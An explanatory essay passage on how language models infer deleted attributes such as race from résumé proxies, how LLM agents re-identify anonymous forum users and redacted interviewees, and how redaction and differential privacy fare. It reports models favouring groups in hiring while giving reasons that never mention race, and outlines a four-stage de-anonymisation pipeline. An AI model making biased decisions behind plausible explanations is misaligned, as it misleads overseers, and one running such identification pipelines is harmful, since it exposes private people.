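Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, avoided this problem by adding their own proxy. They took anonymised IT résumés and added one line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the decisions had to come from that line.

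The language models had to say whether to interview the applicant for a job at Meta, and had instructions not to discriminate. They favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and a similar one that used names, the difference in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points. In all the tests where the researchers found bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. (It didn't come from the diversity language in Meta's description of itself, because it persisted when they deleted those passages.)

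This establishes that the decisions depended on the college, but a college is also associated with prestige, a region and certain subjects, and Morehouse is a men's college. To test whether race was responsible, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented cases to find the pattern of activity inside the open-weight models that distinguished Black from white people. They then held that pattern at a neutral value while the models processed the résumés, and most of the bias disappeared. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a model both represented a deleted attribute and used it. It isn't conclusive, because the pattern could also carry things that the models associate with race, and Karvonen and Marks say they can't definitively isolate race as the only cause.

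The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In tests with names, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the name and pronoun at the top. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning about any of them. It accepted one résumé under the name "Tamika Williams", citing her strong technical background, and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", citing his mainly government and military experience.

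In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in the model's reasons. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, assess eight of these résumés 500 times under each name, and grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning. The name changed how often the model gave certain reasons, such as that the applicant was overqualified. On average, these shifts accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Each reason looks legitimate on its own, so someone reading one assessment can't notice the pattern. These résumés included names, but a proxy could plausibly work in the same way.

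*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that used only the sort of details people leave on an anonymised résumé. The researchers wrote 100 neutral résumés for the Singapore job market and made 40 versions of each, varying the languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to represent four ethnicities and two genders. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Tan and colleagues conclude that such details can materially affect hiring decisions, and that asking a model to explain itself may make the bias worse. Employers could delete the hobbies without losing much, but languages are harder to delete because some jobs require them.

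### When a proxy is also a good reason

A lender asks about an applicant's income because people with more money can repay a loan more easily. Income may also correlate with ethnicity. Deleting income would make the lender's predictions worse for everybody, and few people would consider asking about it discriminatory.

Hardt and colleagues show that outcomes alone can't distinguish a legitimate predictor from a proxy for the group. They imagine two situations in which 88% of one group of applicants repay and 12% of the other. In both, $A$ is an applicant's group and $Y$ is whether the applicant repays, each either 1 or −1.

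In the first, the lender has a noisy sign of whether the person will repay, such as a financial record, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. It also has a feature that reveals the group, such as the language spoken at home. The most accurate score adds the two together:

$$R = A + X_2$$

This looks like profiling, since two people with the same financial record get different scores because of their group. In the second situation, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth, $X_3$, and repayment depends on wealth and nothing else. The most accurate score is then

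$$R = X_3$$

which seems much fairer. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that $A$, $Y$ and $R$ have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. An auditor who has everybody's group, score and repayment record would therefore get identical results from any test, whether the lender was profiling people or looking at their wealth. Having the features as well doesn't help unless the auditor also knows what they mean or what causes what.

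A gap between groups isn't enough to establish whether a model uses a feature as a proxy. That also depends on why the feature predicts the outcome, and people will disagree about the reason. For example, a career break may mean that an applicant's skills are out of date, or it may indicate only that she has children.

A stricter approach would be to delete every proxy, or to require decisions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Under the independence requirement, if repayment rates differ between groups, even a lender that knew for certain who would repay couldn't lend to exactly those people, because its decisions would correlate with the group.

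*RedacBench* measures how much other information is lost when a model deletes indirect clues from ordinary text. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 essays and emails, and marks which of them a given policy makes sensitive. When GPT-5-mini masked words, 42% of the sensitive facts disappeared and 76% of the others survived. When it rewrote the texts twice to remove indirect clues as well, 81% of the sensitive facts disappeared, but only 38% of the others survived.

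### Why an audit needs the deleted attribute

To find out whether a model treats men and women differently, an auditor has to know each person's gender. The formula for the gap contains $G$, so nobody can calculate the gap from records that omit gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure the effect of deleting pronouns only because they had first used the pronouns to label everyone's gender.

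Hardt and colleagues give an example from lending, based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that ignores race and applies the same cut-off to everybody would make 99.3% of the maximum profit. But among people who would not default, Black applicants would be much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. This may be partly because the scores were less accurate for minority groups. A lender without data on race couldn't have discovered any of this.

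Gichoya and colleagues therefore want medical image collections to include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that others can check how models perform on each group. Checking this doesn't require giving the model the attribute. Dwork and colleagues note that their approach can evaluate a classifier using information that the classifier never had. So a bank could keep ethnicity in a separate file that only its auditors can open. The file would itself be sensitive, and the bank would have to protect it.

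An auditor who doesn't have the attribute could estimate it from proxies, but the errors would distort the result. Suppose the employer's auditor guesses each applicant's sex from the four details in the earlier example and is right 67% of the time. If the errors are unrelated to the hiring decisions, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like about 3.4, because each guessed group includes many people of the other sex. But if the hiring model marks down career breaks and the auditor treats them as a sign that an applicant is a woman, the gap can look larger than it is.

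## Identifying a person from details that were left in

The details that reveal an applicant's sex can also identify the applicant. Each detail left in a record rules out everyone it doesn't fit, and after enough details only one person may remain.

Suppose somebody in a city of a million people writes anonymously on a forum and mentions four things about himself. The figures are invented.

| Detail | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left | Information |
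|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 5.6 bits |
| Is a man | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 3.3 bits |
| Is 34 years old | 1 in 40 | 50 | 5.3 bits |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 1 | 5.6 bits |

Together the details give 19.9 bits of information, enough to identify one person in a million. Identifying one person among everyone alive takes only 33 bits, as Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*.

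The second row says 1 in 10 because that is the share of men among the city's nurses. Half of all residents are men, but multiplying by a half would leave 10,000 people, five times too many. For a female nurse, the same shortcut would also give 10,000, when there are really 18,000. The multiplication is valid only if each fraction describes the people who are still left. With $N$ people at the start and details $d_1, d_2, d_3$, the number remaining is

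$$N\cdot P(d_1)\cdot P(d_2\mid d_1)\cdot P(d_3\mid d_1,d_2)$$

Citywide fractions give the same answer only when the details are independent. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) includes an example with twelve medical records. Six of the patients are white and five are women, so multiplying the fractions predicts 2.5 white women. There is only one, and anyone who knows she is in the file can learn that she has high blood pressure. Nobody knows what share of a city's 34-year-old male nurses have twins, so calculations like the one in the table are usually rough estimates.

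### Birthdays and film ratings

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. This famous figure may be too high. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) estimated 61% from the same census and 63% from the 2000 census, and couldn't explain the difference from Sweeney's estimate.

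Golle's method multiplies fractions only where that is safe. Birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year, wherever people live. So if $n$ people share a ZIP code, a sex and a year of birth, the chance that a given one of them has a birthday to himself or herself is

$$\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}$$

For a typical person under 50, $n$ was about 200, which makes the chance of being unique 58%. Golle took $n$ from the census instead of calculating it, because age and ZIP code are far from independent. A 21-year-old man in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, shared his age, sex and ZIP code with 4,099 others, so he had almost no chance of being unique.

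To name a person who is unique in a file, an attacker needs a second list that has the same details along with names. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for such a list, the register of voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, sex, date of birth and ZIP code. Many states were releasing hospital records with the same kinds of details. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test on volunteers for a genetics project. About 579 of them had given their sex, date of birth and ZIP code, and Sweeney could name 241 of these, or 42%. By either estimate of uniqueness, some of the others were probably unique too, but the lists Sweeney used didn't identify them.

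Almost anything can serve in place of a birthday. In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program that compares a few known ratings with every record, gives more weight to rarely rated films, and accepts the best match only if it stands out clearly from the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even with dates up to two weeks out and two of the ratings completely wrong. (The information from several films can't simply be added up, because their audiences overlap.)

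The 99% figure is for an attacker who already has eight ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for real ratings on IMDb, a public film site. They tried only a few dozen users and found two strong matches. One of the two people had Netflix ratings that suggested political and religious views their public ratings did not.

This attack needed data in neat columns and a program written by experts. General-purpose models have since reduced the need for that expertise. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 plain-language instructions, two slightly altered ratings and a pool of 1,000 Netflix users. GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 did worse than the 2008 method, at 53%.

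### Naming people from what they write

Most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary sentences. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify people from those sentences.

Any such test needs people whose names the researchers already know. For their first test, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and deleted details that would lead straight to the person in a web search, such as usernames and personal websites. It kept details too broad to identify anyone on their own, such as a university, a favourite café or an interest in chess. An agent, meaning a model that can run its own web searches, then tried to identify each person.

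The agent offered a name for 251 of the 338 users and was right about 226. Its precision, the share of offered names that were correct, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of people who could be found that it named correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker who names people only when very sure will have high precision and low recall.

Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on three smaller groups as well:

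| Group | People | Named correctly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 27% | 82% |

People in the career-advice group were harder to identify because many of them wrote about software in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects. Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and they probably say more about themselves than people who are.

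### The four stages

An agent's success is hard to analyze because the search engine may account for some of it. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system with four separate stages, which matches an account to a candidate from a fixed pool.

1. **Extract.** A model turns a person's posts into a short list of traits. An invented example in the paper includes a paediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps pythons and brews mead.
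2. **Search.** Another model converts each list into an embedding, a long row of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system keeps the 15 or 100 candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the candidate most likely to be the same person. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores how convincing each match is and drops those below a threshold. The score may be the model's stated confidence, or it may come from a tournament in which a model repeatedly compares two proposed matches and picks the more plausible one.

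Raising the threshold raises precision and lowers recall, so Lermen and colleagues could report recall at 90% or 99% precision.

They built two kinds of test set. The first again used people who had linked their accounts themselves, and the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The second split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as different people. In one version, the first half came from Reddit's main film forum and the second from smaller film forums. In another, the halves came from different periods separated by a year. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to each task.

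| Test | Candidates | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision | Four stages, recall at 99% precision | Four stages, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit, two periods | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit, film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

The Netflix method looks almost useless here partly because it had so little data. In the LinkedIn test, its input was limited to attributes from a list of 332, such as cities, employers and programming languages. Its first choice was still right for 5.1% of people, but its scores couldn't separate the right choices from the wrong ones. The reasoning stage helped most with telling right choices from wrong ones. With only the embeddings, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%.

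In the film test, both methods used only titles, estimated ratings and dates. For almost half of the users, only one film appeared in both halves of their history. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of those users, but 48.1% of the users with ten or more such films. Extra details therefore made users much easier to identify, even when each detail was only an opinion about a film.

Splitting an account in two avoids relying on people who link their profiles, but it has its own bias. The two halves are naturally alike, whereas someone with a secret second account may write about different things there.

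### The size of the crowd and the chance of a match

A recall of 45% means little without the number of candidates, since a coin toss between two candidates finds the right one half the time. Lermen and colleagues varied the number of candidates in the LinkedIn test and found that recall at 90% precision fell slowly, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with 89,000. Extrapolating this trend would give 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million.

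The chance that the person is in the pool at all matters more. In the tests above, every search had a correct answer. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and a real attacker would often be looking for somebody who isn't there. Let $\pi$ be the share of searches that have a correct answer. Among those, the attack names the right person in a share $t$ and a wrong person in a share $w$. When there is no correct answer, it names somebody anyway in a share $f$. Then

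$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+\pi w+(1-\pi)f}$$

With invented values of 50% for $t$ and 1% each for $w$ and $f$, the same attack gives very different results:

| Searches with a correct answer | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

In the last row, 19 out of every 20 people named would be the wrong person, which could be worse for them than for the author of the posts.

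An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match, and calculated that the system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer. The test is too small to support this estimate. To reach those figures, the system could wrongly name someone in at most about one in a million searches that have no correct answer. The test included only 5,000 such searches, so the system must have made no mistakes on them. Its true error rate could still be about 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

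Lermen and colleagues argue that their recall may be too optimistic for ordinary users, but that an attack that abstains when it should shouldn't make more wrong guesses about them. This is plausible for people in the pool, but the formula shows that it doesn't guarantee the same precision when most people are outside the pool.

### Interviews that somebody had redacted

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. It had asked the 125 scientists it interviewed to describe a recent research project from start to finish. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of these transcripts and matched six to specific publications, for less than $0.50 per attempt. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy,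 not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. It named eleven, but the researchers were left with nine because two of the transcripts contradicted what was known about the person named. They had no list of the participants' real identities to check against, so the nine matches are their own judgement. The scientists were also easy targets, because the projects they discussed are described in published papers that name their authors. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 participants, most of whom weren't scientists, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%.

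Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The best systems named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The researchers then took 143 interviews in which at least one system had named the person and redacted them with Presidio, a tool for masking personal information. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one system still named the person in 85% of the interviews. Presidio had changed less than half a percent of the text. The systems often identified people from a combination of a job, a project and a number of years, which may contain no name to mask.

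These interviews also show that models can name people from memory. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, so blocking searches would not have been enough to protect everyone. Lermen and colleagues suspect that their own models had seen Hacker News and Reddit in training. They argue that memory can't be the whole explanation because more reasoning improved the results, but that is weak evidence, since reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers. Whether a model relies on memory makes little difference to the person it names.

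### What used to protect people

Lermen and colleagues argue that anonymous users were safe mainly because identifying them took too much work. A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, but few people were worth the hours it would take. Lawyers in the United States call this protection practical obscurity. The information is public, but so scattered that hardly anybody will put it together. European law recognises something similar. In 2014, the EU's highest court ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts, although the notice was public.

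The agent in the Hacker News test cost $1 to $4 per person. At that price, trying to name all 89,000 active users would cost roughly $90,000 to $360,000. A government could easily afford that, although it would be a lot of money for a stalker.

Lermen and colleagues didn't pay human investigators to attempt the same task, but *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with professional investigators on a related one, finding private facts about consenting volunteers. The agents did as well as the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the prices as $16 and nearly $300. Some of the findings came from combining facts that were harmless on their own. For example, one volunteer's current and former partners had each left traces of when their relationship with the volunteer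 began or ended, and the overlap revealed an affair.

These results fit the claim about cost, but newer models may also be able to identify people in ways that investigators couldn't on any budget. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports on a test with 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55.4% of them, with no web search and no list of candidates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named 5.4%. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't simply have memorised who wrote them. It probably recognised the writing style, perhaps helped by the subject. Deleting names and places from a review doesn't change its style, and few human readers know the styles of thousands of researchers. Academics publish a great deal under their own names, though, and someone who has written little online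 would be much harder to recognise.

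## What would count as real removal

Anyone who publishes redacted text has to decide when to stop deleting. Hospitals, courts and researchers have several rules for this, some much stricter than others. Here is an invented note to try them on:

> Ruth Adler, 43, seen on 12 March 2024 in Millbrook. Teaches the cello and keeps bees. Diabetes well controlled. Continue insulin.

The hospital wants to give the note to researchers without letting anyone learn that Ruth Adler has diabetes. The secret is the link between the person and the disease, so the hospital can protect it by hiding either who she is or what she has.

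### Deleting everything on a list

The simplest rule is a fixed list of things to delete. Under HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, a hospital can use the "Safe Harbor" method, which covers 18 types of detail. They include names, phone numbers, exact dates and places smaller than a state. Once all 18 have gone, as Ochs and Habernal explain, the privacy rules no longer apply and the hospital may publish the rest:

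> [NAME], 43, seen in 2024 in [PLACE]. Teaches the cello and keeps bees. Diabetes well controlled. Continue insulin.

Most people in Millbrook could still name the cello teacher who keeps bees. The last item on the list is a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and a careful lawyer might argue that it covers this combination. But then somebody has to work out which combinations are unique, which is the work a list is meant to avoid. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes the same problem among children with cancer, where the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient even when the standard identifiers are gone.

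Software can also miss items that are on the list. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a tool that was trained on one collection of hospital notes and found only 39% of the names in another, where simple dictionary tools found 97%.

HIPAA offers a second route, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is low. That requires some way of measuring the risk.

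### Hiding in a crowd

One measure is the size of the crowd that a person could be hiding in. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it fits at least k records. To reach k = 5, the hospital makes the details vaguer until at least four other notes match:

> Woman in her forties, a teacher, seen in 2024. Diabetes well controlled. Continue insulin.

Somebody who knows that Ruth's note is in the file now has one chance in five of picking it out. But if the file comes from a diabetes clinic, all five women have diabetes, and the reader learns Ruth's diagnosis without knowing which note is hers. k-anonymity only limits how well a reader can match a person to a record. A later refinement, l-diversity, also requires the diagnoses within each group to vary.

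The hospital must also decide in advance which details an outsider might know. This is hard even in a table, as Netflix found when film ratings turned out to identify its subscribers. In free text, any phrase can be a quasi-identifier, and most notes contain some phrase that no other note does. Morris and colleagues built their system, which could sometimes name the subject of a nearly blank biography, as part of an attempt to solve this problem. According to Ochs and Habernal, the method keeps redacting a text until a model's estimated chance of identifying the person falls below a limit. It uses this estimate instead of a count of matching records, so the quality of the result depends on the model.

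### Counting the ways to fill the gaps

Gusain and Leith propose counting the texts that could have produced a redaction. If many different originals are plausible, the real one is hiding among them. Suppose the hospital leaves Ruth recognisable and hides the disease instead:

> Ruth Adler, 43. ████████ well controlled. Continue ███████.

If a hospital deletes a patient's diagnosis from a record but leaves "insulin" in, a model might still fill the gap with "diabetes", "type 1 diabetes", "blood sugar" or "glucose". All four completions reveal the same condition. The same could happen with asthma and an inhaler, or epilepsy and one of a dozen drugs.

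Gusain and Leith propose grouping completions by meaning and counting the groups, but they leave a proper study of this for later. Instead, they measured the share of gibberish among the 100 best completions from BART, the text-repairing model that failed to recover "Singapore". Almost none of the completions were gibberish when they masked less than about 20% of the informative words, and almost all were when they masked more than about 80%. A simple classifier's topic predictions became less accurate as the share of gibberish rose, so they suggest redacting until that share passes a threshold such as 70%.

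That test measures how much deletion it takes before BART fails, and a better model would fail only after more. Passing it also requires a lot of deletion. Gusain and Leith suspect that hiding a broad fact, like the subject of an article, takes much heavier redaction than hiding a small one.

Even a proper count would need to account for how likely each answer is. If a model lists ten possible diseases but assigns 90% probability to diabetes and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, the entropy is 0.79 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing between 2<sup>0.79</sup>, or about 1.7, equally likely diseases. A count of ten would make the redaction look far safer than it is.

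### Rewriting until an attacker fails

A more direct test is to attack the text and see what comes out. Staab, Vero and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to profile Reddit users, turned this into a method of redaction in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model reads the text, guesses personal attributes and points out the clues it used. A model then rewrites the text to weaken those clues, and the process repeats. With Ruth's note, the attacker would probably report the cello and the bees, and after a round or two the hospital might have this:

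> A woman in her forties has well-controlled diabetes and should continue insulin.

This is probably the best version so far. It fits a huge number of people, and the researchers still have everything they needed, because the revealing details were unrelated to the disease.

The method protected Reddit users better than conventional anonymisers did on every attribute tested, and further rounds helped. All the models tested, including GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Yi-34B, hid more when they rewrote the text with the attacker's feedback than without it. But GPT-3.5's versions were somewhat less useful because it changed more of the text.

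Ochs and Habernal object that sending private text to a commercial model for rewriting already discloses it. A hospital can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Their other objection, that rewriting comes with no formal guarantee, is harder to answer because future attackers may recover information that current ones can't.

The earlier results from *RedacBench* give an idea of what this kind of rewriting loses. Its 514 texts are 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. Some of the 8,053 facts listed for these texts are only implied. For example, if a writer attended a meeting at a company, the list may include that the writer works there. The benchmark has 187 policies, such as one to keep instructors' names confidential. A language model judges which facts a reader could still infer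 after redaction.

Across eleven models, masking words removed only 35.9% to 51.6% of the sensitive facts. Adversarial rewriting removed more. The table gives the percentage of sensitive facts each method removed, followed by the percentage of harmless facts it kept.

| Model | Removed: masking | Removed: one rewrite | Removed: two rewrites | Kept: masking | Kept: one rewrite | Kept: two rewrites |
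|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5-mini's 80.9% is the highest removal rate in the benchmark, but the same two rewrites destroyed more than 60% of the harmless facts. A program that deleted facts at random would remove both kinds at the same rate, so the percentage of sensitive facts removed and the percentage of harmless facts kept would add up to 100. For both masking and two rewrites, the totals run from 116 to 124, depending on the model. By this rough measure, rewriting a text twice deletes more of everything but is no better than masking at telling sensitive facts from harmless ones. A single rewrite did slightly better, with totals of 117 to 128. The comparison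 is a little unfair to rewriting, because the last sensitive facts to be removed are probably the hardest to separate from harmless ones.

Less strict measures can hide this loss. Another model rated how closely GPT-4.1's rewritten texts matched the originals in meaning, and one rewrite scored 80 out of 100, slightly above masking. Yet only 55% of the harmless facts survived that rewrite, compared with 82% after masking. Rewriting also adds some false statements. About 3.4% of the facts in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts had no basis in the originals.

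A redactor also needs to see the whole document. When GPT-4.1-nano redacted each text a few sentences at a time, the share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. A sentence about a weekly injection may look harmless until a later paragraph mentions blood sugar.

A test against one attacker does not establish a lower bound on security, though the developers describe their results as a practical one. A stronger attacker might recover facts that this one missed, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was weaker than several of the models it judged. Other features of the test could overstate how much information remained. The judge only had to determine whether a given fact followed from the text, which is easier than guessing the fact from nothing. The Enron and Clinton emails may also have been in its training data, so it may have counted some facts as present because it had memorized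 them.

The developers warn against fully automatic redaction in medicine, law and finance, but American agencies are adopting AI tools for redaction. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) describes plans to use them for freedom-of-information requests, where the tools might lead agencies to withhold even more than they do now.

### Limiting what any attacker can learn

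Differential privacy doesn't depend on a test against a particular attacker. It is a property of the procedure that produces the output. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $T$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in T]$$

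The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose the hospital asks Ruth whether she has diabetes, but first has her toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She says "yes" 75% of the time if she has diabetes and 25% of the time if she doesn't. The first probability is three times the second, so $e^{\varepsilon}=3$ and ε is about 1.1. A reader who gave her a 10% chance of having diabetes will raise it to 25% after hearing "yes", and no amount of computing power can get more information from her answer.

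| ε | Most that the odds can be multiplied by | A 10% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.96% |

For comparison, the word "insulin" multiplied the odds of diabetes by 60 in the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, which corresponds to an ε of 4.1.

The coin tosses hide whether any one patient has diabetes, but the hospital can still estimate the share of patients who do, because the randomness mostly cancels out over the group. If 1,000 patients answer this way and 10% of them have diabetes, about 300 will say "yes", and the hospital can work back from 300 to 10%.

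### Why no useful release can prevent every inference

In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a published dataset that they couldn't have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, showed in 2006 that no useful release can meet this goal.

Her best-known example is about height. Suppose a friend of Ruth's knows that Ruth is 5 cm shorter than the average woman in her country, but doesn't know the average. A statistics office then measures 10,000 women and publishes an average of 165 cm. The friend now knows that Ruth is 160 cm tall. The friend needed both facts to work this out, but Ruth may not have been among the women measured, so deleting her record wouldn't have helped.

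The same argument applies to any useful release, not just to averages. A useful release tells people something they didn't know, and there could always be someone whose background knowledge lets them work out a secret from that new fact, as the friend does. Only a release that teaches nobody anything is therefore safe against every possible reader. In the extreme case, the reader already has an encrypted copy of the secret and the release contains the key. This is equivalent to the earlier file with two exclusive-or fields, where the reader already knows one field and the release provides the other.

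Differential privacy therefore offers a weaker guarantee: it limits what Ruth's own record adds, but not what a reader could learn about her from other people's records. If all heights lie between 120 and 200 cm, changing one woman's height moves the average of 10,000 by at most 0.008 cm. The usual method adds random noise with a typical size of that figure divided by ε. At a strict ε of 0.1, the noise is typically less than a millimetre, so the friend still knows Ruth's height almost exactly, even though the statistics office has protected all 10,000 women's records very well.

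Similarly, a differentially private medical study could establish that people who take insulin nearly always have diabetes. Good studies should establish such facts, but this one also lets readers infer a diagnosis that was deleted from a patient's note if the note still mentions insulin.

### Noise in sentences

Differential privacy works well for counts and averages over many people, but Ruth's note is about one person. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that language has no natural unit to protect. If the unit is the whole text, any note must be able to come out looking like any other, which takes so much noise that little meaning survives. If the unit is a single word, the guarantee is easy to meet but hides very little.

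Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, rewrote whole BBC news stories with a differentially private method and trained a classifier to sort the results into five subjects. The classifier was right 98.5% of the time with the original stories, 89.4% with an ε of 1,000 per document, and only 46.7% with an ε of 500. Yet even at 500, the differential privacy guarantee allows an output to be about 10<sup>217</sup> times as likely with one original as with another, which rules out nothing of practical interest. The noise may still help protect privacy, since their own method without noise, which replaces each sentence with a model's guess, kept the stories more useful but was no better than the noisy methods at stopping attacks.

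Protecting single words looks cheaper. One early method turns each word into a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, moves the point at random, and writes down whichever word is now nearest. Its guarantee depends on the distance $d$ between two words $x$ and $x'$. For any output word $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x)=z]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=z]$$

Suppose ε is 1, and "insulin" lies one unit from "metformin", another diabetes drug, and six units from "paracetamol". An output can then be at most 2.7 times as likely when the original word is "insulin" as when it is "metformin", but up to 403 times as likely as when it is "paracetamol". Ruth's note might come out as "continue metformin", which hides which drug she takes but still reveals her disease. Ganesh and colleagues make the same point about swapping one medication for a similar one.

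The surrounding words make this worse. The method adds noise to each word separately and limits only what each word reveals on its own, but a real note contains several clues to the same secret. Suppose that five noisy words each multiply the odds of diabetes by 3. Together they multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and raise a 10% probability to 96%.

Strictly speaking, there is a guarantee for the whole text, because the budgets of the separate words add up. But the total is huge. In one collection of restaurant and shop reviews, with about 209 words each on average, a budget of 1 per word adds up to about 208. For two reviews that differ by one unit of distance at every word, the permitted factor is $e^{208}$, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. So the guarantee for a single word is meaningful but leaves out the context, while the guarantee for the whole text includes the context but is too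 weak to matter. (Replacing words one for one also reveals the exact length of the original.)

### Getting the words back

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested whether language models can undo this noise. They gave each model three noisy texts with their originals, then asked it to restore other noisy texts. The texts were Yelp reviews, Enron emails and posts from a mental-health forum.

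The models recovered some of the meaning. On the forum posts, with a medium amount of noise from the early method, similarity to the originals rose from 0.43 to 0.54 after GPT-4o-mini's reconstruction and to 0.59 after Llama 3.3's (1 is a perfect match). With heavy noise, the models were more likely to write a fluent story based on the wrong words. Recovery is possible because a large ε allows more of the original information to remain in the text. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because no later processing can weaken differential privacy.

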